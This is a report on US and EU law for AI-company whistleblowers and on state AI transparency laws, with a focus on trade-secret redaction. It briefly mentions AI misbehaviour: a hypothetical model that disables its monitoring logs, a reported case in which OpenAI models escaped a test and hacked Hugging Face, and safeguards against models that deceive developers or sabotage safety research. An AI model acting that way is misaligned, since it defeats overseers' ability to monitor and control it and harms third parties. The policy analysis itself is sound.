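To enforce an NDA, a company does not have to prove that the information is a trade secret. It usually needs to show only that the contract covers the information and that the employee disclosed it. Coverage can be very broad. In *FirstEnergy Corp. et al v. Pircio* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio considered a lawsuit against a former employee of the consulting firm Clearsulting, whose staff promised never to disclose "any Confidential Information to any person not then employed by Clearsulting". Taken literally, that rules out telling the police or the employee's own lawyer.

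A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the company and can apply even when the criticism reveals no confidential information. A former employee could breach one by criticising a safety report that the company had published. Companies can also enforce silence without going to court by making pay or shares conditional on it.

Broad confidentiality agreements are practical because narrow ones would leave each employee to decide what counts as a trade secret. According to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal research institute LawAI, a company may choose broad terms out of caution and unintentionally deter whistleblowers.

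### The immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act

Senators Leahy and Grassley proposed the whistleblower provision that Congress included in the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA) in 2016. The provision, now 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b), gives individuals immunity from criminal and civil liability under federal and state trade secret law if they disclose a secret in one of the ways it permits.

An employee can disclose a trade secret in confidence to an attorney or to a federal, state or local government official. Disclosure to an official may be indirect, so a lawyer can pass on the documents. Lawyers have a professional duty to keep the secret, and the Trade Secrets Act requires federal officials to do the same, so competitors should not learn it. Peter Menell, a law professor at Berkeley, calls this arrangement a "cone of silence" in *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets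 Act* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017).

The employee must also make the disclosure "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". The employee can report a suspicion without proving that anyone broke the law.

The other route lets an employee include a trade secret in a complaint or other court document filed under seal, meaning that the court keeps it from the public. This suits cases under the False Claims Act, in which a whistleblower sues on the government's behalf and the complaint stays sealed while the government investigates. An employee who sues over retaliation for reporting a suspected violation may also give the secret to a lawyer and use it in the case, as long as any document containing it is under seal and nobody discloses it without a court order.

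Employers must mention the immunity in any contract about confidential information that they have made or updated since the DTSA became law. A reference to a company policy on reporting suspected violations is enough. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §1833*, the rule protects contractors and consultants as well as employees, and an employer cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from a person it failed to notify. The penalty is mild, since the employer can still obtain an injunction and ordinary damages, and the NDA remains valid.

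The immunity does not cover disclosure to the press or the public, even when the company has plainly broken the law. It also does not cover disclosure to foreign officials or to outside evaluators such as METR, whose staff are neither government officials nor the employee's attorneys. In 2024, an employee could have reported a suspected violation to the US AI Safety Institute under the immunity, but not to its British counterpart.

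The largest gap in the immunity is for dangers that break no law. Suppose Larkfield, the fictional developer whose model disables its monitoring logs, decides to release the model anyway. An employee who sends the test report to a federal official has immunity only if they suspect that the release, or something Larkfield said about it, was illegal.

### How courts have applied the immunity

The first reported decision went against the employee. In September 2016 lawyers at Unum, an insurance company, interviewed Timothy Loftus, a director of disability benefits, during an internal investigation of how the company handled claims. Later that week he removed boxes of documents and a laptop from the office after hours. He returned the laptop but gave the documents to his lawyer, and Unum sued. The court refused Loftus's request to dismiss the trade secret claims because it could not yet tell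 what he had taken or whether he planned to use it for anything besides investigating a violation. It ordered Loftus and his lawyer to hand the documents to the court, destroy their copies and give nothing to third parties without permission.

Menell argues that the court misread the provision. Congress granted an immunity, which should end a case early, but the court treated it as a defence that an employee must prove after months of litigation. The cost of those months deters people from reporting. In Menell's view, once an employee swears that only a lawyer or an official has seen the documents, the company should have to produce concrete evidence to the contrary. But a company in Unum's position seldom has such evidence, because it does not know what is in the boxes or who has read the documents. Menell's rule would let some theft go undetected in order to protect honest reports, and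 Congress probably intended that trade-off when it chose the word "immunity".

In 2018 a federal court in Pennsylvania became the first to dismiss a claim under the immunity provision, in *Christian v. Lannett*. A former manager had sued her employer for discrimination, and the company responded that she had kept its trade secrets and disclosed some to her attorney. According to Winston & Strawn's *Immunity Granted for First Time Under Defend Trade Secrets Act*, she made the disclosure under a court order. Her purpose was easier to establish than that of Loftus, who had not filed a lawsuit. *Defend Trade Secrets Act First Claim Tossed Based on Whistleblower Immunity* (2018) concludes that the immunity is easier to invoke after suing.

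The employee in *FirstEnergy* had not sued anyone when he disclosed the documents. Michael Pircio worked for Clearsulting, which provided audit services to the energy company FirstEnergy. In 2020 a corruption scandal involving a former FirstEnergy subsidiary led to the indictment of the speaker of the Ohio House of Representatives. Pircio downloaded 57 FirstEnergy files and gave them to a lawyer, who sent them to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to the companies, he downloaded the files after Clearsulting had dismissed him.

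The court dismissed the trade secret claims before the parties exchanged evidence. The companies had attached to their complaint a letter in which Pircio's lawyer stated that only counsel and, through counsel, government officials had received the files. The companies speculated that Pircio had other motives, but the court held that impure motives would not matter if he had disclosed the files no more widely than the statute allows.

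The companies also argued that the immunity covers disclosing a secret but not acquiring it. The provision does not excuse other illegal acts, "such as the unlawful access of material by unauthorized means", and Pircio had allegedly opened files unrelated to his work. The court replied that exceeding one's permissions does not fall within the DTSA's definition of "improper means". Otherwise a whistleblower who was immune for handing over a document could still be liable for obtaining it. The court also dismissed the contract claim to the extent that it depended on the trade secret allegations, although the immunity mentions only trade secret law. It left the remaining state claims for another court.

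The decision also discusses *Sorensen v. Polukoff*, a Utah case in which the immunity protected disclosures to counsel and the Justice Department but not the alleged use of the same information to solicit patients and encourage malpractice claims.

These trial court rulings do not bind other courts. They suggest that an AI researcher who copies the records of one evaluation and shows them only to a lawyer is in a much better position than one who takes everything they can access. But Pircio could cite a criminal indictment, while a researcher with an alarming test result may not be able to name any law the company has broken.

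### Securities rules and public policy

SEC Rule 21F-17, in force since 2011, forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating with the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC first used the rule against a restrictive agreement in 2015, when it penalised KBR, an engineering contractor, for telling witnesses in internal investigations that they needed permission from the company's lawyers to discuss the interviews. The SEC had no evidence that KBR had stopped anyone from reporting. In January 2024 J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million over agreements that discouraged clients from contacting the SEC.

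The rule also covers private companies, because they sell securities to investors and employees. However, it protects only communication with the SEC about securities law. Lying to investors about a dangerous model's test results may violate that law, but releasing the model does not in itself violate it.

Courts can also refuse to enforce an NDA when enforcement would harm an important public interest. Before 2016 some courts recognised a similar privilege to disclose trade secrets, which depended on the kind of information, how the person had obtained it and the purpose of the disclosure. The limits are hard to predict, so an employee may learn whether an NDA was enforceable only after breaking it. Kilic observes that US law has no defined list of public interests for courts to weigh in trade secret cases. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), an employee who suspected fraud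 against the government copied almost eleven gigabytes of company files. The federal appeals court for the western states saw some merit in a public policy exception but did not decide whether one existed, because an exception would not have excused such indiscriminate copying.

### Article 5 of the EU directive

As written, European law protects disclosure more broadly. Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive requires a court to dismiss a trade secret claim if the defendant revealed misconduct to protect the general public interest. The article does not restrict who may receive the information, so it can protect a disclosure to a newspaper. Misconduct can include behaviour that no statute prohibits. A recital adds that courts may excuse someone who had every reason to believe in good faith that the disclosure met the conditions.

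Article 5 also protects workers' disclosures to their representatives. But the directive limits only the remedies for trade secret claims, so an employer might still sue for breach of contract or dismiss the employee. A 2019 EU directive prohibits retaliation against people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields, and sometimes protects those who go public. Neither directive would have helped an employee in San Francisco much if the employer sued in California.

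### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that the exit agreement at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, barred departing employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. According to Kelsey Piper, who broke the story, even acknowledging that the agreement existed violated it.

OpenAI employees often received most of their pay as equity that vested over time, after which it was supposed to be theirs permanently. Documents that Vox obtained gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release of claims or lose their vested equity. In two cases the exit paperwork expired after seven days, and the company resisted requests for more time to consult a lawyer. When one former employee refused to sign, OpenAI then warned him that he would not be able to take part in future tender offers, the occasional sales at which staff of a private company can turn their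 shares into cash. By excluding former employees from these sales, the company could make their equity almost worthless to them without cancelling it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had joined OpenAI in 2022, resigned in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement that would have limited his freedom to criticise the company. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* puts the equity he risked by refusing at about $2 million, and he estimated that it made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. He still had a duty of confidentiality under an agreement he had signed when he was hired.

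On 18 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for the provision on cancelling equity. He wrote that the company had never used it and that he had not known about it. Vox then published incorporation documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave the company wide powers over former employees' equity. His signature made it harder to accept that he had not known, though it does not prove that he had read those clauses. Another executive, Jason Kwon, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the company had noticed it about a month earlier.

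On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so. It also removed the non-disparagement language from its standard exit papers and released former staff from it, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The release covered criticism of the company but not disclosure of confidential information. No court had ruled on the agreements, and Bullock and Arnold point out in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (2025) that the reversal left the law unchanged, so any AI company could propose similar terms again.

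### The Right to Warn letter and the complaint to the SEC

On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four still at OpenAI. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

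The signers argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems and have only weak obligations to tell governments, and none to tell the public. They asked the companies to accept four principles:

1. Companies would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested pay or equity.
2. They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
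3. They would let current and former employees raise concerns with the same bodies and with the public, provided that trade secrets stayed protected.
4. They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

These were requests for voluntary commitments. Even a company that accepted all four could later withdraw them, unless it wrote them into its contracts.

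Whistleblowers from OpenAI filed a formal complaint with the SEC, and on 1 July they wrote to its chair, Gary Gensler, asking for an investigation. They alleged that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, that employees needed the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities, and that the agreements required employees to give up whistleblower rewards created by Congress. According to *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs*, their lawyers cited both the DTSA's immunity provisions and Rule 21F-17.

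The complaint did not require proof that OpenAI's models were dangerous, because the agreements could be unlawful under Rule 21F-17 for discouraging people from reporting. Promising to fix them would not necessarily prevent a penalty, since the SEC had penalised KBR after KBR agreed to change its wording. OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. On 1 August Senator Grassley (2024), co-author of the DTSA immunity, asked Altman for copies of the revised agreements, and asked how many employees had requested permission to contact federal authorities since 2023 and whether OpenAI had granted it. The SEC announced no action against OpenAI over the agreements that year.

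### Did whistleblower law reach AI risks?

The letter's central legal claim was that ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they "focus on illegal activity", while many AI risks are not yet regulated. This was largely correct in California, where most of the leading developers have their headquarters. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code forbids employers to retaliate against workers who tell the government or their company about a suspected violation of any law or regulation. LawAI calls the statute quite strong but notes that it does not protect workers who report a serious danger that breaks no law. Employees could also argue that a dismissal violated a clearly established public policy, such as protecting public safety, but a court might not have agreed.

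The claim did not hold for some other workers. According to *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*, New York protects reports of a serious and specific risk to public health or safety. LawAI notes that federal law has similar rules for government employees and for railroad workers who report hazardous conditions. These examples also show that a law can define a reportable danger without referring to a legal violation. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that federal law has protected disclosures of "substantial and specific" dangers for decades.

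New York law could protect an employee's job after they reported a danger that broke no law. The employee could still face a trade secret claim, however, because the DTSA immunity required a suspected violation of law.

Existing law was most useful to an employee reporting a danger when the company had lied. Bullock and Arnold imagine a developer whose tests show that a new model can plan devastating cyberattacks. The company adds safeguards that its staff consider easy to defeat, misrepresents the test results in public and releases the model. Bullock and Arnold think it highly uncertain whether this is illegal, and they doubt that an employee who reported it would have any remedy if dismissed. But the false statements give the employee grounds to suspect fraud or a deceptive business practice. If the company had said nothing about its tests, the model would be just as dangerous, but the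 employee would have a much weaker case.

The table applies these rules to an employee of Larkfield in California in June 2024.

| What the employee discloses, and to whom | Immunity from a trade secret claim | Job protection under section 1102.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that Larkfield lied to investors about its tests, to the SEC in confidence | Yes | Yes |
| The same evidence, to a newspaper | No | No |
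| A dangerous test result with no suspected violation, to a state agency | No | No |
| The same test result, to an outside evaluator | No | No |

A person without immunity is not necessarily liable. Larkfield would have a weak trade secret claim over the test result alone, but it could still sue for breach of the NDA.

### The case against open-ended disclosure

A law that protected every disclosure about AI risk would also cause problems. LawAI warns that companies could obtain a competitor's model weights and research secrets by hiring an employee who had access to them. Publishing details of a dangerous capability could also help criminals or hostile governments reproduce it, and an employee who sincerely wants to warn the public may misjudge which details are safe to publish.

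One answer is to protect reports about lawful dangers only if they go to a designated government office that can keep them secret. That would remove most of the risk to trade secrets, but the office would need the expertise to understand the reports and the power to act on them. In 2024 the United States had no office dedicated to receiving AI whistleblowers' reports. Other developers and the public would also learn nothing from the reports unless officials decided to tell them.

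The letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* accepted much of this objection. It supported open criticism only "so long as trade secrets and other intellectual property interests are appropriately protected". It also agreed that employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should first use an adequate anonymous process once one existed. Until then, it held that employees should remain free to report their concerns to the public.

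They did not say who would decide whether a company's process was adequate. It is also unclear whether the confidential information that employees could publish as a last resort included trade secrets, such as the name of the remedy that failed in Larkfield's tests.

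## State laws that require publication but allow redaction, 2025 and 2026

In the 2024 *Right to Warn* letter, AI company employees complained that their companies had no obligation to tell the public about the risks of their systems. California created such an obligation in September 2025 with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), and New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws. All three laws require the largest developers to publish safety evidence but let them remove trade secrets first.

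SB 53 is much weaker than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a year earlier, in 2024. SB 1047 would have prohibited some releases, required audits and created a regulatory board, according to Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026). After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, and SB 53 follows their recommendations. A California Assembly committee described SB 53's approach as "very light-touch".

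### Who must publish under SB 53, and what

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose AI model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

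Each large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews those decisions and safeguards before releasing the model or using it extensively in-house. It must also cover technical standards, outside assessments, the security of unreleased model weights, critical safety incidents, internal governance, the risks of internal use, and updates to the framework itself. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

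SB 53 sets almost no minimum standard for these practices. For example, the framework must describe how a company "approaches" outside assessment, and a company could apparently comply by writing that it rarely uses any. But whatever a large developer writes becomes binding, because the state can penalise it for breaking its own framework.

The second document is a transparency report, which a developer must publish by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A system card that contains the required information is enough. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and a way to contact the company. Only large developers must also provide safety evidence, by summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and other steps they took under the framework. A start-up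 that has raised billions of dollars but has little revenue can therefore release a frontier model without publishing any test results.

The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of behaviour:

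- The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information available in similar form elsewhere and from lawful activities of the federal government. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

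This definition limits what the public gets to read. If the fictional developer Larkfield ran its tests to find out whether its model could escape control and cause a disaster on this scale, it would have to summarise the results. If it ran the same tests only to find out whether customers could rely on the model, it could probably leave the results out.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. A large developer that breaks the law faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the California Attorney General can sue to collect it. The penalty provision does not mention smaller frontier developers, who must also publish the basic report.

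### The redaction clause

SB 53 allows a developer to redact the frameworks and transparency reports it publishes when "necessary to protect" its trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, the safety of the public or US national security. The developer may also remove text when another federal or state law requires it. The developer may not redact text only to avoid embarrassment or to keep an ordinary promise of confidentiality to a business partner.

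The word "necessary" is the main restriction on redaction. If Larkfield could protect the design of its training bonus by removing two numbers, it would struggle to argue that removing the whole paragraph was necessary. But the statute does not define a trade secret or require anyone to approve a redaction, so Larkfield first decides for itself what counts as a trade secret and which redactions are necessary.

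The developer must also "describe the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version. Larkfield might write that it removed two sentences about a training method because competitors could copy it. However, the duty applies only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". This exception is reasonable because a precise description of a secret test could reveal the test, but it also means that readers may get the least explanation for the most sensitive redactions.

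SB 53 requires the developer to keep the unredacted information for five years but does not expressly give anyone a right to ask for it. The Attorney General could sue, arguing that a heavily redacted report is not the "compliant document" that the law requires, and then seek the full text as evidence. But the Attorney General would first need some reason to suspect the redaction, and the published version might not provide one. Members of the public cannot sue under the publication rules.

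The ban on misleading statements may offer another way to challenge a redaction. If Larkfield published "the model passed our final safety tests" but blacked out the next sentence, which reported that the model had failed the same tests a week earlier, the remaining text could mislead readers even if the missing sentence contained a real trade secret. No court has yet had to decide how the ban applies when the law also permits the redaction.

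### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after lawmakers agreed to amend it, and she signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Hochul had objected that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (DWT, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

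The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed the original provisions and replaced them with text largely copied from SB 53. The compute and revenue thresholds, the definition of catastrophic risk, and the contents of a transparency report are the same, and the redaction clause is almost identical.

When New York amended its act, it removed its most direct check on redactions. The version Hattingh reviewed in September 2025 let the attorney general and the state's homeland security division request an unredacted copy of a company's safety protocol. An earlier State Senate draft also defined trade secrets in terms that closely followed federal law. The amended act has no definition and no express right of access. Developers must keep the unredacted text for five years, as in California, but the act does not specify who may read it.

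In other respects New York's law is stricter than California's. A framework must describe the company's practices "in detail", and a repeat violation can carry a penalty of up to $3 million. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by the large developers, will administer the law and can write regulations. The office may consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks. The act does not specify whether the office could demand unredacted copies, so a developer might challenge a regulation that required them.

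Another bill in the New York State Senate would require each large developer to hire an outside verifier every year. The verifier would report on whether the developer had followed its framework, where the framework needed more detail, and whether the redactions complied with the law.

### Illinois and the other states

On 6 July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, the first state law of its kind to require an independent audit every year. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, write that this requirement takes the act significantly further than the other two states' laws. The audits and the duty to publish a framework both begin in January 2028.

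The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains the same redaction clause as SB 53, but it also gives the company's auditor access to the unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the act. The company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can forbid copying or note-taking. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the findings. The audit covers compliance with the whole section that contains the redaction clause, so the auditor should have to consider whether each redaction was necessary.

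State officials may see less than the auditor does. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If those officials ask to see the report, the company can still redact it. If an auditor concluded that Larkfield had used a weak trade secret claim to hide a serious danger, Larkfield might be able to remove the passage explaining that conclusion. The act exempts any unredacted audit reports held by the state from public records requests, which suggests that legislators expected officials to obtain some, but it does not require companies to hand them over.

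*Regulating the Frontier*, an October 2026 comparison by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, lists enacted laws in California, New York and Illinois, but not in Michigan, whose bill Hattingh also reviewed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, finds that the most demanding proposals failed while laws that resembled the industry's existing practice passed.

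| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to publish a framework begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Who has an express right to the unredacted text | Nobody | Nobody, though a new office can write regulations | An auditor whom the developer hires |
| Who can take a disputed redaction to court | The Attorney General | The attorney general | The attorney general |
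| Special limit on redacting trade secrets that the public needs to know | None | None | None |
| Maximum civil penalty for breaking the publication rules | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

### Hattingh's criticisms and the enacted laws

Hattingh published his critique two weeks before Newsom signed SB 53. He mainly argued that a company could obey these laws completely and still hide the information readers most needed. A testing method can be a valuable secret and also the only basis for judging whether a test was any good. Outsiders might need databases or model weights to understand a risk, and nobody can list in advance which details will matter. The bills protected the trade secret in every such conflict.

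His second criticism was that the bills did little to stop companies from claiming doubtful secrets. A company had to justify each redaction, but the bills set no standard for the justification. Officials in most of the states could request the full text, but the bills did not require them to do so or specify what they could do afterwards.

The first criticism applies equally to the three enacted laws, since none weighs the public's need for information against the company's interest in secrecy. The second also applies in full to California, and New York's amendment made the problem worse by removing officials' right of access. Illinois's auditors partly address it. Hattingh had doubts about them when he read the draft, because a disputed trade secret claim calls for evidence and argument, and auditors chosen by the developer might lack the motivation or expertise to examine one. The rules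 on financial interests reduce the concern about motivation, but a specialist in AI safety may still know little about trade secret law.

Hattingh proposed two changes. The first is his public-interest exception, which would apply when disclosure was "necessary to reasonably inform the public" about a catastrophic risk or how the company manages it. The company could still redact the same passage on another ground, such as public safety. The second is for legislators to add specific rules where they already know the right answer. For example, they might always let companies withhold model weights and always require them to describe a test in enough detail to show whether it was adequate.

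The second change was a procedure for challenging redactions. A developer would send its proposed redactions and reasons to the attorney general, who would compare them with the legal standard. If the attorney general objected, the developer could defend its claim or suggest another way to convey the information, and would then publish a corrected version. States could make these reviews mandatory or optional, decide how strong the developer's justification had to be, and assign the reviews to an independent body instead of the attorney general.

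These proposals would change the result in some cases but would not settle every case. Under SB 53, Larkfield could probably redact the name of its failed remedy. Under Hattingh's limit, the attorney general could argue that the public needs the name as a warning to other developers. Larkfield would reply that "one attempted remedy failed" is enough to inform the public reasonably about its own model. That is a respectable argument, and the official ruling on it would need technical staff. If reviews were optional, they might be as rare as the EPA's challenges to secrecy claims over chemicals.

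Hattingh considers the public-interest limit more important than the procedure, partly because letting companies redact every trade secret now could strengthen a takings claim against a stricter law later. He also mentions a proposed federal AI liability law with a simpler test. To get the law's protection from lawsuits, a developer would have to publish certain information and could redact only trade secrets "unrelated to the safety of the artificial intelligence product".

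### Would companies write less?

Restricting redactions could lead companies to disclose less. Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (November 2025) reported that companies were unsure how to protect their trade secrets under SB 53. The simplest method is to leave the secrets out of the document. A transparency report needs only a summary of each assessment, so a company that could not redact a passage might write a vaguer summary instead.

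Hattingh acknowledges that developers would keep "significant freedom" over what to include and how to phrase it. He thinks this shows that his proposals would not burden companies unreasonably, but the same freedom could make them ineffective. Larkfield, for example, could avoid a dispute with the attorney general over the name of its failed remedy by leaving the remedy out of its report.

Redaction is also more useful than omission to anyone who investigates later. A company that can black out a paragraph may be willing to write it, and must then keep it for five years. The redaction clause imposes no such duty for material left out of the document. Readers also benefit, because they can see that something is missing and have a reason to ask about it.

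But developers already have an incentive to omit information. Under all three laws, a developer has to explain a redaction but can often omit the same fact without telling anyone. It also has a reason to write a vague framework, because precise commitments are easier to break and each violation can lead to a penalty. Hattingh's limit would add to these incentives, but they would exist without it.

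A legislature that wants detailed reports has to specify what they must contain. New York's law uses the words "in detail", which is a start, but a company and a regulator could easily disagree about how much detail that means. A stricter rule might require the number of trials, the rate of dangerous behaviour, the margin of error and every remedy the company tried. Pesticide makers could not avoid disclosure by writing less, because they had to submit test data to get a registration. But AI testing methods change quickly, and a list written into a statute could soon require tests that no longer reveal much. A regulator could update the list more easily than a legislature, and New York's new office may have the power to do so.

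### Compliance and enforcement

The largest companies did not have to change much to comply with SB 53. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Bloomberg Law that they were "basically already doing these things". Anthropic, which had endorsed the bill, published a separate framework for SB 53 shortly before the law took effect. The law firm ZwillGen still warned that existing safety protocols and model cards might need more detail, and that misleading disclosures could now lead to civil liability.

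The first public accusation that a company had broken SB 53 came in February 2026 and did not involve a redaction. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated as a "high" cybersecurity risk under its own framework. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that the rating triggered special safeguards against a model that deceives its developer or sabotages safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

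OpenAI denied breaking the law. It called the wording of its framework ambiguous and said the safety report published with the model had clarified that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also operate independently for long periods. OpenAI concluded from indirect tests and the judgment of its own experts that GPT-5.3-Codex could not do this, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure the ability. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the framework did not look ambiguous to him.

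In this dispute, publication let outsiders compare two of OpenAI's documents, find an apparent contradiction and get the company to explain itself. They could not settle the factual question, though, because the company's conclusion rested partly on expert judgments they could not check. A full explanation of those judgments might have been more useful than removing any redaction. SB 53 requires a summary of the results but does not clearly require the reasoning behind them.

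The case also raises the question of when a clarification counts as a change. Under SB 53, a developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Read literally, this appears to let a company relax a rule, release a model under the relaxed version and tell the public several weeks later. The ban on misleading statements would still apply in the meantime.

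The Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. Later that month Attorney General Rob Bonta said he was building an AI accountability programme. According to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026), his office was investigating xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, over sexually explicit images, which SB 53 does not address. Bonta does not appear to have announced any enforcement action under SB 53 by early December 2026. That could mean companies are complying, investigations are still confidential, or violations are hard to detect.

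*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by ARI, an advocacy group that favours stronger AI rules, predicted the last of these problems. It pointed out that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state depends on journalists, whistleblowers and its own suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, is more favourable. It describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws and calls it a "critical first step", but concludes that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models.

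Pressure to amend California's SB 53 grew in 2026 after OpenAI models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI, which had originally opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The law had not covered the hack, and state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, called that gap a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

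### Federal preemption

Congress can preempt state laws, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it. It also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

On 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws. It told federal agencies to challenge those that impeded a "minimally burdensome national standard" (DWT, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The order did not itself repeal any state laws.

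In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The preemption would apply to laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). That might well include the publication duties in SB 53.

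Federal attempts at preemption had not changed the state publication duties by early December 2026. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, has opposed each attempt and maintains that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the differences between states to outlast the November midterm elections but thinks the new Congress could pass a federal standard.

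The effect on redactions would depend on the wording of such a standard. If Congress adopted SB 53's redaction clause nationwide and barred states from adding to it, New York could not restore its officials' access to unredacted documents, and Illinois might have to end its audits before the auditors had examined any reports. Congress could also add a public-interest limit on redactions or a right to challenge them, neither of which any state has yet enacted for AI safety reports.

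## The constitutional challenge to compelled disclosure in xAI v. Bonta

Even if Congress leaves state disclosure laws alone, a court could strike one down. On 29 December 2025 xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, over Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), which requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. It was the first lawsuit to argue that an AI disclosure law destroys trade secrets. In its complaint, xAI called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

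Training-data summaries are not safety evidence. Readers might learn from one that a model was trained on public web pages, but not how often the model disables its monitoring logs. The courts' reasoning will guide later disputes over safety evidence, but the outcome of xAI's case would not settle whether a state can order a company to publish its test results.

### What AB 2013 requires and what xAI says it would reveal

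Governor Newsom signed AB 2013 in September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians, even for free, and it covers releases since January 2022. The developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets on its website. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) counts twelve required topics, including the sources or owners of the data, its approximate size, any cleaning, collection dates, and whether it contains personal information or copyrighted material. The law exempts some security, aviation and defence systems. It sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law. Unlike SB 53, it has no clause that lets developers redact trade secrets.

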